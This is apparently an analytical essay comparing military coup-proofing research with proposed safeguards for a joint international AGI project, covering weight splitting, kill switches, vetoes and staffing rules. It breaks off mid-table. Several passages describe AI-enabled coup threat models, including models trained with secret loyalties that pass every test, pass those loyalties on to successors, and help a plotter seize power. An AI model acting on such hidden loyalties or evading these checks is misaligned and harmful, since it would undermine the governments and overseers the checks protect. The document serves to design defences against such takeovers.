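Danger from abroad could also bias the comparison. Böhmelt and colleagues report that states in a threatening neighbourhood invest less in coup-proofing, a pattern that Pilster and Böhmelt found in their 2011 study. Such states also have strong reasons to train hard and buy good equipment. If their armies do well because of that training and equipment, a statistical comparison may overstate the harm done by coup-proofing.

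Coup-proofing may change which wars a country fights. Using data from 1962 to 2000, Powell finds that leaders at risk of a coup tend to start international disputes, which he interprets as an attempt to distract from trouble at home. The tendency weakens as counterbalancing increases. If leaders with strong guard forces stay out of reckless wars, their armies will look better in the statistics than they are. But Sudduth cites research suggesting that leaders of coup-proofed regimes face few consequences at home for losing a war. Such leaders might enter risky wars that others would avoid, which would make their armies look worse than they are.

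War also affects the risk of a coup, so an army's performance can influence coup-proofing as well as result from it. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani, 2016) finds that coup risk falls during prolonged wars. A ruler whose army holds out for years may therefore relax his coup-proofing, and a researcher who measures it late in the war could mistake that relaxation for the cause of the army's endurance. Biddle and Long avoid this problem by counting only coups from before the war.

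One remedy would be to compare each army with itself before and after a change of policy. Iraq's war with Iran allows this, but the comparison is hard to repeat across many countries. Few change their policies in the middle of a war or fight two similar wars, and their force structures change slowly. In data on 145 states from 1976 to 2005, Böhmelt and colleagues find that one year's score for rival forces strongly predicts the next year's.

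The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Several kinds of evidence point to some loss, and the case studies suggest a plausible mechanism. But the estimates are probably inflated because they also pick up the effects of weak states and safe neighbourhoods, while crude measures of coup-proofing shrink them. Nobody has worked out which error is larger.

### Few wars and poor records

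The sample of 223 battles is effectively much smaller because Biddle and Long give each pair of opponents a single coup score for a whole war. Thirty battles between the same two armies therefore provide little more evidence about coups than one battle does. Biddle and Long use robust standard errors, but unless those also account for the grouping of battles within wars, the true margin of error is wider than the one above. Most of the battles come from a few conflicts, chiefly the world wars, Korea and the Arab-Israeli wars, and no one can say exactly how the original compilers chose which battles to include.

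The casualty figures come from a database that a private research organisation compiled for the US Army. In 1984 army historians checked 159 entries from eight randomly chosen battles and judged 67 per cent wrong and another 18 per cent questionable. In 1986 and 1987 the army corrected the errors it knew about, but a later review of 419 entries for twentieth-century battles found 48 double counts. Biddle and Long removed the duplicates, checked 33 figures against official histories, and corrected the six that were off by at least a fifth.

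They argue that the remaining errors make a real effect harder to detect but can't create a false one. This is right if the errors are random, but coup-proofing might itself affect the records. If frightened officers elsewhere hid their losses as Saddam's commanders did, coup-proofed armies would appear to have lost fewer men than they really had, and the studies would understate the harm. Where historians had to rely on the enemy's claims instead, the studies could overstate it, since armies tend to exaggerate the losses they inflict.

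De Bruin (2021), in *Mapping coercive institutions*, writes that researchers have lacked reliable data on state security forces that they could compare across countries and over time, and offers a new dataset covering 1960 to 2010. The dataset should help researchers distinguish a palace guard from a border force, but it can't correct casualty reports that officers falsified at the time.

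## Do the measures prevent coups, and can an army avoid the cost?

A ruler who would otherwise lose power to the army may be better off weakening it. But it is hard to tell how often coup-proofing works, because the plots it deters leave no record. Studies of long-lived regimes can also mislead. Quinlivan compared three governments that had survived, so he couldn't show how many other rulers took the same precautions and fell anyway.

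### How a rival force stops a coup

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, studied both rulers who fell and rulers who survived. She compiled data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news reports (De Bruin, *6+1 Questions*, 2021). The data cover each force's supervision, staffing, equipment and deployment, so she could identify the forces that might resist an army.

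De Bruin finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. Nearly half of all attempts succeed, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her 2020 book, so rulers have a lot to gain from better odds. Army strength doesn't seem to explain the result, because it correlates only weakly with both counterbalancing and the success of coups.

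A rival force might stop a coup by making it harder to organise. Officers in one army meet all the time without arousing suspicion, but commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so plotters can't sound them out and have to hope they will go along once the coup starts. The rival force might also fight back. Its commanders have reason to expect a military government to disband or demote them, since they could help the old ruler return, and the plotters can't convincingly promise to leave them alone.

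De Bruin studied sixteen coup attempts in detail, twelve of which failed. She found that the threat of resistance mattered much more than obstacles to coordination. Sixteen cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate (the true rate could be from about half to over nine in ten), but they help show why coups fail.

The limits on joint training and communication that Talmadge blames for much of the damage to armies protect the ruler by making plots hard to organise. If most of the protection comes instead from forces that would resist a coup, a ruler might keep an independent force near the palace, let the army train freely, and be nearly as safe with a much better army. De Bruin's cases can't prove this, because they include only plots that led to an attempt, and the limits may have stopped others earlier. Talmadge also doubts that even a good palace guard can count on beating a competent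 army.

In a joint AGI project, safeguards that rely on plots being hard to organise will lose much of their value if AI systems can replace human accomplices. Staff from other member states would still have a reason to resist a takeover, because they and their governments would lose by it. But a presidential guard can resist a coup because it is armed, and foreign staff would need some comparable means.

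Sudduth calls the statistical evidence on rival forces somewhat mixed. In the studies she reviews, Powell finds fewer coup attempts and fewer successes where paramilitary forces are large relative to the army, but no effect from the number of separate forces. Böhmelt and Pilster find no relationship between counterbalancing and a coup's success, but they find that attempts are least common at middling levels of counterbalancing. Counts of forces can miss a small guard in a good position, which may be why De Bruin finds an effect where others don't. Rival forces probably do help to defeat coups, but the evidence is weaker than De Bruin's study alone suggests.

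### The dangerous first year

Counterbalancing doesn't seem to deter plotters. De Bruin finds that rulers who practise it face no fewer coup attempts, and that they face more in the year after they create a new force. She attributes the increase to officers' resentment of the new force, which takes status and money from the army. Officers who expect to become weaker have a reason to act soon.

Whether a new guard makes the ruler safer depends on how much it lowers the success rate of coups and how much it raises the number of attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers attempt a coup in four years out of a hundred and half the attempts succeed. The ruler then has a 2 per cent chance of being overthrown each year. Suppose the guard cuts the success rate to 30 per cent but doubles the number of attempts in its first year. The risk rises to 2.4 per cent that year and falls to 1.2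 per cent in each later year. Over a decade, the yearly risks add up to about 13 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without the guard. Building it therefore makes sense for a ruler who expects to last ten years, but not for one who is mainly worried about the next twelve months.

This calculation leaves out the harm that failed coups do. After Turkey's failed coup in 2016, President Erdogan purged the armed forces and the public service and arrested political opponents. De Bruin also finds that coups rarely turn into civil wars, but that an armed counterweight makes this more likely. A force willing to resist can defeat a coup, but it can also turn a quick change of government into a long fight. De Bruin contrasts two coup attempts in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war.

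The risk of a coup may depend on the kind of counterweight a ruler creates. De Bruin compared four rulers who created new ones in the 1960s and 1970s. Fidel Castro in Cuba and Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone built up paramilitary police and stayed in power. Soldiers overthrew Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, who created a presidential guard, and Modibo Keïta of Mali, who created a popular militia. Across all the countries she studied, new militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. She finds no statistically significant change after new presidential guards or militarised police. These results fit the police and militia cases but not Nkrumah's presidential guard, and he may simply have been unlucky or unpopular. Police may cause less resentment because they have an obvious job that isn't the army's.

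### Does the new force provoke the coup?

The rise in attempts has another possible explanation. A ruler may build a new force because he sees that his officers are restless, and restless officers are more likely to attempt a coup whatever he does. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin acknowledges that she can't find evidence to favour her explanation over this one.

Research on when rulers coup-proof helps a little. Kyzym asks how any dictator manages to build a rival to the army when the army can retaliate. Kyzym argues that timing matters and finds that counterbalancing grows moderately after failed coups, which suggests that a failed coup is a good time to do it. The army's boldest plotters may be dead, in prison or abroad, and the ruler has an excuse to act. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Koga similarly argues that coups,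 including failed ones, give dictators a brief opportunity to consolidate power. She uses data on purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003.

De Bruin's result could arise without any provocation if many new forces were created after failed coups. Countries that have just had one coup attempt tend to have more, so attempts would follow new forces even if no officer resented the forces.

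But *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival* finds that leaders do less coup-proofing as the risk of a coup rises, using a measure that combines several indicators of armies' willingness and ability to stage one. An army that is ready to strike can deter a ruler from weakening it. If the most endangered rulers hold back, those who do build new forces should face a lower risk than average, and a rise in coup attempts afterwards looks more as if the new forces provoked them. Both patterns could be true, since a failed coup shows that an army was dangerous but may also leave it too weak to retaliate. The timing of a new safeguard probably matters, but it would be rash to conclude that the safeguard itself causes coups.

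We can reasonably infer that members of a joint AGI project should agree on the checks at the start. A check added later takes power from people who already have it, and they may resist.

### Watching the army from inside

The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2020 that some regimes avoid the trade-off Sudduth describes, keeping political control of their armies without losing fighting power. If he is right, these regimes must have a way to control officers that doesn't depend on making them incompetent or keeping them apart.

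One candidate is the political officer, a loyalist whom the regime commissions into the army to watch for signs of disloyalty. Matthews (2022), in *Don’t turn around, der Kommissar’s in town*, tested the effect of political officers in dictatorships from 1950 to 2010. He found strong evidence that they prevent coup attempts, but not that they help defeat coups already under way. They can prevent attempts because they are scattered among the units, where they can hear of a plot early and report it through their own channels. But they are isolated, so they can't fight as an organised force once the shooting starts.

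Political officers therefore have roughly the opposite strengths to De Bruin's rival forces, which help defeat coups but don't seem to deter them. Mozambique's ruling party survived a coup attempt in 1975, the year of independence, and introduced political officers in 1978. By the time Matthews wrote, the country had gone more than forty years without another attempt, despite a long civil war.

Matthews's results suggest that supervisors who watch but don't command can prevent coups, which was unclear from the case of North Vietnam's army. But regimes with political officers often have strong ruling parties too, and according to earlier research, such parties lower the risk of coups by sharing out jobs and settling disputes. Some of the apparent effect of political officers may therefore be due to the party.

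The record of foreign-backed dictators raises the same problem. The political scientist Adam Casey reports that these dictators lasted a little longer on average than other autocrats, but only because of those the Soviet Union supported (*Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats*, Democracy Paradox, 2024). American, French and British support made no difference. Soviet clients may have lasted because they copied the Soviet way of controlling an army, but Moscow may also have chosen more stable clients or been more willing to rescue them.

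None of this proves Reiter's case. A political officer costs much less than a second army and needn't stop units from training together. But informers can make officers afraid to talk to their own staff, as happened in South Vietnam under Diem. The harm political officers do probably depends on whether they only report on commanders or also share command.

### The Red Army's commissars

The Soviet Union switched between the two arrangements four times in little more than five years. A statute of August 1937 gave the Red Army military commissars, in the same year that Stalin began his great purge of the officer corps. Three years later the government abolished the statute to restore "full unity of command" (Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies*, 1940). It made the political officers deputies to the commanders.

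Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and within four weeks the Soviet Union had restored commissars to its army. Under the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941), every regiment and division had a commissar who was responsible "equally with the commander" for its performance in battle. The commissar had to help the commander and strengthen his authority, but he reported to somebody else and also had to exercise "rigid control" over the fulfilment of the high command's orders.

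On 9 October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, the Soviet leadership ended shared command again. In *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942), the Presidium explained that the system arose from distrust of the former tsarist officers who served in the civil war. It said that commanders had since proved their loyalty in battle, and that keeping the commissars could become "a drag on the improvement of the administration of troops".

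The usual inference is that Stalin now trusted his officers enough to stop supervising their decisions. Time's *World Battlefronts* drew this inference the following week, noting that an officer no longer had to consult a political colleague before deciding. The Presidium's statement is useful evidence because in it the Presidium admits a military cost, but it was also wartime propaganda, and the Presidium had an obvious interest in flattering officers. The army also had a practical motive, since it had lost huge numbers of officers. The same decree ordered the transfer of more of the best-trained commissars to command posts.

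The Soviet victory at Stalingrad, where the Red Army encircled a German army in November, is weak evidence that the change made the army more effective. The new command system had only six weeks to take effect, and the Soviet Union also had fresh reserves, more weapons and an overstretched enemy. The decree is better evidence of what Soviet leaders believed about shared command than of how much it had weakened their army.

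In July 1941, when the Soviet state was closer to destruction than ever, its leaders divided military command by bringing back the commissars. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that foreign danger makes rulers put competence first. Fear of a coup may not have been the main reason, though. The Presidium asked commissars to keep units ready to fight "to the last drop of blood", which suggests that it was worried about retreat and surrender.

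In 1942 the Soviet leadership kept political officers as deputies who could still watch and report, but made commanders alone responsible for decisions. North Vietnam made a similar change as its war escalated, which slightly strengthens the case for letting foreign staff on a joint AGI project watch routine work without requiring their approval. Two armies are a small sample, though, and both belonged to one-party states where officers could expect punishment if someone reported them.

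### When the cost is smaller

Coup-proofing weakens an army least where rulers have little reason to fear their officers. Sudduth cites Reiter and Stam's argument that democracies have better military leadership mainly because civilian leaders who don't expect a coup can promote on merit. This is consistent with a trade-off between preventing coups and military effectiveness, because a government doesn't have to choose between them if it has never feared its army. A low risk of a coup may also limit side effects such as civil war. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, argues from data for 1971 to 2011 that coup-proofing makes civil war more likely only where the risk of a coup is already high.

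De Bruin limits her conclusions to countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. Her results may therefore be a poor guide to a project whose members are stable democracies. Their officials might obey a court or a parliament without a rival force to make them. But nobody knows how reliably they would do so when tempted by the chance to control very advanced AI.

Shared belief can replace some of the fragmentation, as it seems to have done in North Vietnam, but rulers can't easily tell real belief from faked belief. The Loop's *How dictators try, but ultimately fail, to create loyal bureaucrats* reports that Soviet conscripts in the early 1980s spent 90 to 100 minutes of each working day (about a fifth of an eight-hour day) on political work, with regular tests. It argues that such service can teach future bureaucrats to fake loyalty better. Such indoctrination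 would take time from an army's training and might leave the ruler no safer.

In theory, a serious foreign threat should also make a coup less attractive just when the ruler most needs a strong army, because officers who overthrow the government during an invasion still have to deal with the invaders. Consistent with this, Talmadge and Piplani find lower coup risk in long wars and no sign that war raises the risk. *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999) describes civilian control weakening in both the United States and Russia as the foreign threat receded after the Cold War. The Russian case is weak evidence because the Soviet state had also collapsed.

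Threats from inside the country are different. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can betray a ruler without staging a coup, by standing aside when rebels or protesters try to overthrow him. So a strong rebel threat doesn't necessarily lead a ruler to choose competent officers, because they might let the rebels win.

Rulers can also accept a weak army if they find protection elsewhere. Sudduth describes a study by Brown and colleagues, which finds that between 1970 and 2001 coup-proofed regimes compensated with alliances and weapons of mass destruction. Their armies still fought badly, but the regimes depended on them less.

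Even when foreign danger pushes a ruler towards military competence, the change can be slow. Talmadge argues that very pressing external threats may override fear of a coup "only slowly and partially, if at all". Stalin ended shared command more than fifteen months after the German invasion, and Saddam Hussein made his larger changes over five years into his war with Iran. If AI progress is fast, a joint project that waited that long to loosen a harmful check could lose its lead first.

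## How closely do the proposed checks on a joint AGI project resemble coup-proofing?

Many of the proposed checks work like divided command, and a few work like rival forces. Loyalty vetting has only loose counterparts among them. The most worrying resemblance is that an AI researcher's everyday work can look the same as preparation for a takeover, just as a tank exercise near the capital can. But unlike coup-proofing, which brings a ruler's army no extra soldiers, checks on a joint project may persuade other countries to contribute money, people and chips.

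### A project with nine founders

In January 2026 Forethought published a design called "Intelsat for AGI", together with a draft treaty. The author describes it as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but it is one of the few proposals specific enough to compare with an army's chain of command.

Nine countries would found the project. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and already share secrets. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) have companies that chipmakers can't do without. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but the design leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will join. Taiwan and China could both buy shares later as ordinary members.

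The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning roughly those that don't attack members or train very large models without permission. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies could buy shares but couldn't vote.

Votes are allocated by equity and most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on the values and rules it learns, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

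In Forethought's summary, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty omits this condition. Without it, the United States might need few partners, or none, to carry a major decision.

Two physical safeguards back up the votes. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed. Forethought says both measures are meant to stop the United States from taking full control once the project has built AGI.

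Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the design, suggests splitting the weights with Shamir's Secret Sharing. Suppose any two founders together should be able to recover a secret number. The project draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and gives each founder one point on the line. Any two founders can combine their points to find the line, and therefore the number, but a single point is consistent with every possible number. To require six points instead of two, the project would replace the line with a polynomial of degree five. It would probably encrypt the weights once and split only the key, because the weights are enormous.

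This protects the model well in storage but less well in use. Someone has to unlock the weights to run them, and the data centre's operators might then be able to copy them. The founders would be approving requests constantly if every use needed their approval, but approving only once would give up most of their protection.

The kill switches could be the strongest check in the design. If any founder could use them alone, each would have a veto over the whole project, which the voting rules give only to the United States. That would also create a risk of false alarms. If each founder had a 2 per cent chance each year (an invented number) of shutting the project down without good reason, and the nine founders acted independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent a year.

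Forethought doubts that the United States would accept shared switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If each founder owned the chips on its own territory, the other eight founders could destroy at most half of the project's computing power, and an American usurper would keep the rest.

The design has no rule about the nationality of staff, so split staffing would be an addition. It also doesn't let every member veto decisions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes closer to that by letting each member of its Executive Council veto decisions by the technical body that sets limits on AI. But that agreement is meant to hold AI development back, so delay would matter less there than in a project trying to stay ahead of rivals, although slow updates to the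 limits could let dangerous work through.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) anticipates the complaint about slowness. It explains that the project should be less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy because other countries would have real influence over only a small number of decisions, and the United States would be in charge from day to day. In military terms, this design divides command at the top but keeps it unified at lower levels.

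### Safeguards against the people in charge

In Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar mainly consider a project inside the United States. They recommend against a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government builds one anyway, they want private companies to keep a role in it, and legislatures, courts and ideally allied nations to oversee it. They also want formal rules on how officials may use the AI, and limits on how much any one official can decide alone.

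Davidson and colleagues worry especially about secret loyalties. An executive could train an AI system that passes every test but later helps that executive seize power, and could then have it build the same loyalty into its successors. To prevent this, they would have different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and have several people review all the code. The project would also take a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and keep it in several safe places. This fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's weights.

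Davidson and colleagues warn that many of these security measures could reduce productivity, and that overcautious rules could have large downsides. They argue that a rule that greatly reduces a project's speed or quality is also bad for safety, because someone seeking power can remove it more easily. For example, an executive who wants to abolish a second approval will find it easier if the staff already resent waiting for it.

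*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* also concerns an American project and deals more with accidents than with coups, but it proposes more precise rules for approvals. A board of experts would need a supermajority to give approval at four kinds of checkpoint: before the main training run, after it, before staff start using the model inside the project, and whenever the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. A simple majority would be enough for reversible decisions, such as approving a new test.

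The same proposal would cut the data centres off from outside networks for security. This rules out a remote off-switch, so even the president would have to order a shutdown through a designated person in the project. Forethought's kill switches would therefore need either a connection that attackers might exploit or people on site who answered to nine governments.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson says a well-designed central project could still reduce the risk of a coup from its current level, because so little now constrains AI companies. He thinks several regulated projects would probably reduce it further. Two companies could train AI systems separately and have each system check the other for secret loyalties. In a military robot, one company's AI might control the machine while the other's could shut it down.

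### Matching the checks to a ruler's tools

The table compares the main checks, including split staffing, with the three coup-proofing tools. It also covers security clearances, which any serious project would probably require.

| Check | Nearest tool | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds votes on major decisions | Divided command | Close, but only for a short list of decisions |
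| Model weights split among founders | Divided command | Close while the model is in storage |
| Separate teams and several approvals for sensitive work | Divided command | Close, and it affects daily work |
| Split staffing by nationality | Divided command | Close, with some loyalty vetting if quotas narrow the choice of candidates |
| Several AI suppliers whose systems check one another | Counterbalancing | Close |
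| Shared kill switches | Counterbalancing | Partial: founders can resist a takeover without running a second project |
| Data centres in several countries | Counterbalancing | Loose: hosts could seize them, but the sites serve one project |
| Security clearances | Loyalty vetting | Loose: they are mainly a defence against spies |
| Tests of AI systems for secret loyalties | Loyalty vetting | Close in purpose, but the subjects are machines |
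| Logs, outside audits and reports to several governments | None | Nearer to political officers who watch without commanding |
| Any technician's right to halt a training run | None | The reverse of coup-proofing, which takes discretion away from juniors |

Some of these choices are debatable. A kill switch, for example, also divides command, since it lets one founder stop what the others have ordered. It fits better with counterbalancing because it is mainly meant to let a founder resist after somebody has broken the rules. Like a palace guard, it is useful only if its owner is willing to use it. Davidson similarly argues in the AXRP interview that if 10 per cent of military AI systems are secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent do nothing in a crisis, the plotter can win.

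When one of the proposed checks closely matches a coup-proofing practice, that practice is usually divided command. This is mildly reassuring, because the most striking result in Narang and Talmadge's study of wars was about armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit, and Forethought's design doesn't require the project to turn away able people. But divided command did harm in South Vietnam, and Soviet leaders twice abolished it in the Red Army.

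### When research looks like plotting

Talmadge finds that the skills for war overlap with the skills for a coup, and a similar overlap exists in AI research. Technical staff often fine-tune models (train existing models further), and Davidson and colleagues note that any such process could produce a model that no longer obeys its original rules. A researcher measuring how dangerous a model could be may need a version without safeguards, which a plotter would also want.

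So the project can't just forbid the suspicious activities. It could require several people to approve each one, much as a ruler who fears a coup requires permission for every military exercise, but researchers would then run fewer experiments. Davidson and colleagues instead suggest allowing such work by default, recording it, and later comparing the records with each person's official duties. Like a political officer who only reports, this should slow the work less than prior approval would. But the project might discover a plot too late, since a stolen model could do its damage before anyone reads the log. Davidson and colleagues would also require more approvals for work that uses a lot of computing power, where a hidden loyalty would be hardest to detect. That seems a sensible compromise, because researchers run many small experiments and few very large ones.

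Approval takes time in any organisation, but engineers can shorten some of the delay. *Safety Features* gives the example of an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House, which began operating in 1959 and in its first year cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster delivery doesn't speed up the decision itself, though, and nine governments with different interests might argue for much longer than the time saved.

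Duplicated effort is the second shared drawback. If the project split its computing power equally between two developers so that neither could betray it, each could train a model with only half of the total. Syria's guards similarly kept modern tanks away from the front. But a palace guard can protect a ruler without matching the army, and a smaller AI system might be good enough to audit a larger one. Nobody knows how much smaller it could be. Forethought's design avoids the duplication by allowing a single contractor, but the founders would then depend on that company's honesty.

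Limits on sharing information are harder to classify. Coup-proofed armies perform worse when units can't talk to one another, and secure laboratories also restrict what people can tell one another. A RAND framework for protecting the ideas behind AI treats compartmentalisation, letting people know only what their own work requires, as a core security principle, but acknowledges that stronger protection involves organisational trade-offs. If a researcher in Tokyo doesn't know that a team in London has already tried an idea, she may spend a month repeating the work.

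However, most of this secrecy guards against theft, and an American project with no foreign partners would need it too. Checks against a takeover often require openness instead. Davidson and colleagues want employees, auditors, legislators and government officials to know what the AI can do and who is using it, because a secret plot is easier to carry out when few people can see it. *Safety Features* proposes protecting staff who report dangers and letting them dispute decisions anonymously. A laboratory that protects people who bring bad news might make better decisions because of its checks, unlike Saddam Hussein's army.

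These two aims will sometimes conflict. Forethought says an international project might have weaker information security because more governments would be involved. If the members respond by hiding more from their own staff, the project could end up with the worst feature of a coup-proofed army, mainly to protect information rather than to prevent a coup.

### Partners instead of subordinates

A ruler coup-proofs against people who work for him. He seldom tells them the rules and can dismiss a general over a rumour, so a colonel who doesn't know which success will make him look dangerous may hold back. The members of a joint project would negotiate their checks in advance and publish at least some of them, and every founder would be subject to them. This should remove some of the fear that makes officers passive, because an engineer who knows that a training run needs two signatures can plan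 for it.

The direction of restraint also differs. In coup-proofing a ruler restrains his generals, but in Forethought's design the smaller founders restrain the United States, the strongest member. They have some reason to want this. Forethought reports that under a recent executive order, parts of the American government will have privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do.

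But treaty checks, though perhaps milder than a dictator's, might be harder to remove. Saddam could relax his restrictions in 1986 without asking anyone, but the members of a joint project would have to negotiate. Under the draft treaty, amendments count as major decisions, and a member that feared its partners might refuse to give up a check however much it slowed the work.

Nationality is also a poor substitute for political loyalty, so split staffing does less harm than a ruler's vetting but also gives less protection. A frightened ruler may reject a general because he is competent. Reserving a post for a Canadian narrows the choice, but the project can still appoint the best Canadian. But a ruler's vetting tries to establish whom an officer would support in a crisis, and the project can learn little about that from a passport. A Canadian engineer might help an American usurper for money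 or out of conviction, and an American colleague might report the plot.

Security clearances investigate individuals more closely. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues for extending clearances, or something like them, to AI companies. Its evidence is about spies and thieves, including workers who used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets to benefit China. Such vetting could exclude many good researchers, especially if it depended on citizenship or family ties abroad. But a purely national project would probably exclude more of them, so it would be wrong to blame the joint project's checks for the whole loss.

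### Laboratories and battlefields

Waiting for permission probably does less harm to a research project than to an army. A battalion that waits a day for permission to attack may lose the chance for good, whereas waiting a day to start a three-month training run adds about one per cent to the time it takes, and the researchers can usually do something else in the meantime. They can also repeat a failed experiment. An army depends on units that have practised together and can act at once under fire, while researchers can often work separately and combine their results later.

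Approvals needn't cover everything researchers do, either. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) compares nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls, and finds that vetoes in all three apply to particular decisions, not to the pursuit of knowledge. Non-proliferation rules, for example, restrict enriching uranium but not studying its chemistry. A joint project could similarly require votes on large training runs and deployment while leaving its researchers free to test ideas.

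AI fits this pattern less well than uranium does. A chemist can study uranium without making a bomb, but AI researchers often learn what a method can do by building a more capable model with it. The line between study and production would also move as methods improved, because the same computing power could then produce a stronger system.

Delay might also come to matter more in research, as it does in combat. Davidson and colleagues expect that sufficiently advanced AI systems could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in one day. If such systems did most of the research, stopping them for a day to wait for an approval could lose as much work as a human team does in months. The delay would do less harm if the systems had other useful work, or if the project was waiting for chips anyway. Still, the argument that research is slower than combat becomes weaker as a project nears its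 end, when the members would have the most reason to insist on their checks.

The designers of safeguards are at least trying to limit how much the safeguards reduce effectiveness, which rulers who fear for their lives often don't. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe protection that could plausibly stop the world's most capable state hackers, and say that frontier AI needs security standards "optimised" for productivity. But stating that aim is not evidence that anyone can achieve it yet.

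### What the partners bring

The benefits of checks on a joint project could make up for their drawbacks if other countries won't join without them. Forethought expects partners to share the cost, supply skilled people and secure the chip supply. It also thinks some of the best American researchers would be more willing to join an international project than a purely national one. It hopes the extra money would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would be otherwise.

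A small calculation shows how much this could offset. Suppose that pooling increases the project's resources by a fraction *g*, that checks waste a fraction *c* of its effort, and that output rises in proportion to resources. The project does better than a national one without checks if

(1 + *g*)(1 − *c*) > 1

If pooling increases resources by half, the project can lose up to a third of its effort to checks and still produce as much as it would without pooling. If pooling adds only a tenth, the limit is about 9 per cent. These figures assume that output grows in proportion to resources. Extra researchers and chips usually bring diminishing returns, so the true limits are probably lower.

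The right value of *g* depends on what the partners would do without a joint project. The United States already buys Dutch chipmaking machines and hires foreign researchers without giving anyone a kill switch. Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold equipment, forbid their citizens to work on American AI or close their markets to it. It concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close and that they might lose all power to whoever built it. If allies would keep supplying machines and researchers anyway, the checks would still protect them from an American takeover but would add little to the project's resources.

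## Would national vetoes slow the project?

National vetoes would almost certainly slow the decisions they covered. Whether they slowed the whole project would depend on how many decisions they covered and how much the members disagreed. In the European Community of the 1970s, laws that needed every government's consent took about four times as long as laws that needed only a large majority. A veto over releasing a finished model would probably delay the project much less than one over everyday research, but it might not cover some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

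### The price of consent

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) asked what voting rule a person would choose for a group he belongs to. As more members have to agree, he expects less harm from decisions that go against him, but reaching agreement takes more time and effort. Under unanimity he expects no such harm, because he can block any decision that would hurt him. The best threshold minimizes the total of expected harm, time and effort. If agreement took no time or effort, unanimity would always be best, as they explain in *The Rule of Unanimity*.

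Agreement becomes much harder to reach as the threshold nears unanimity. If a proposal needs six votes out of nine, a member who asks too much for his vote may get nothing, because the others can seek another member's vote instead. If it needs all nine, every vote is indispensable, and the most stubborn member gets the best terms. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, from the same book, Buchanan and Tullock describe towns where any fifth of the neighbouring owners can block an exception to the planning rules. They think it is much easier to get the consent of 80 per cent of the neighbours than of all of them. If so, a joint project that replaced unanimity with a two-thirds rule would avoid much of the bargaining and keep much of the protection.

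Buchanan and Tullock would set different voting thresholds for different decisions. Where a decision could severely harm someone, such as by taking away his property rights, they expect him to insist on near-unanimity and accept the bargaining it requires. A decision that might give one country control of the world's most powerful AI would surely fall into this category, but the choice of a cooling system could be made with a lower threshold.

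Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) defines a "veto player" as anyone whose agreement is needed for a change. Change becomes harder, or at least no easier, when there are more veto players or when their aims are further apart.

Nine founders with vetoes might agree almost as easily as two or three if their aims are similar. Suppose the project has to test every model for twelve months before release, and two founders with vetoes want to shorten that period, one to two months and the other to ten. The founder that wants ten will accept anything from eight to twelve, because those periods are all at least as close to ten as the current twelve. Giving a veto to a third founder that wants six months changes nothing, because it would accept any period up to twelve. But a founder that wants fourteen months would block every reduction.

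Whether national vetoes slow the project depends on what happens when members disagree. If every training run needs the members' consent, a disagreement stops the project. But if runs continue until the members vote to halt them, one reckless government can veto the halt, which makes the project more dangerous instead of slower. Tsebelis adds that when a political system can't produce change, judges or bureaucrats may step in and make the rules. In a deadlocked AGI project, the contractor's managers could do the same, even though they are among the people the vetoes should restrain.

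### Nine founders and one proposal

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose nine founders vote independently, and each approves a proposal with probability *p*. The chance that all nine approve is *p*⁹. The chance that at least six approve is the sum of the chances of exactly six, seven, eight and nine approvals:

84*p*⁶(1 − *p*)³ + 36*p*⁷(1 − *p*)² + 9*p*⁸(1 − *p*) + *p*⁹

| Chance that each founder approves | All nine approve | At least six approve | At least six approve, including the United States |
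|---|---|---|---|
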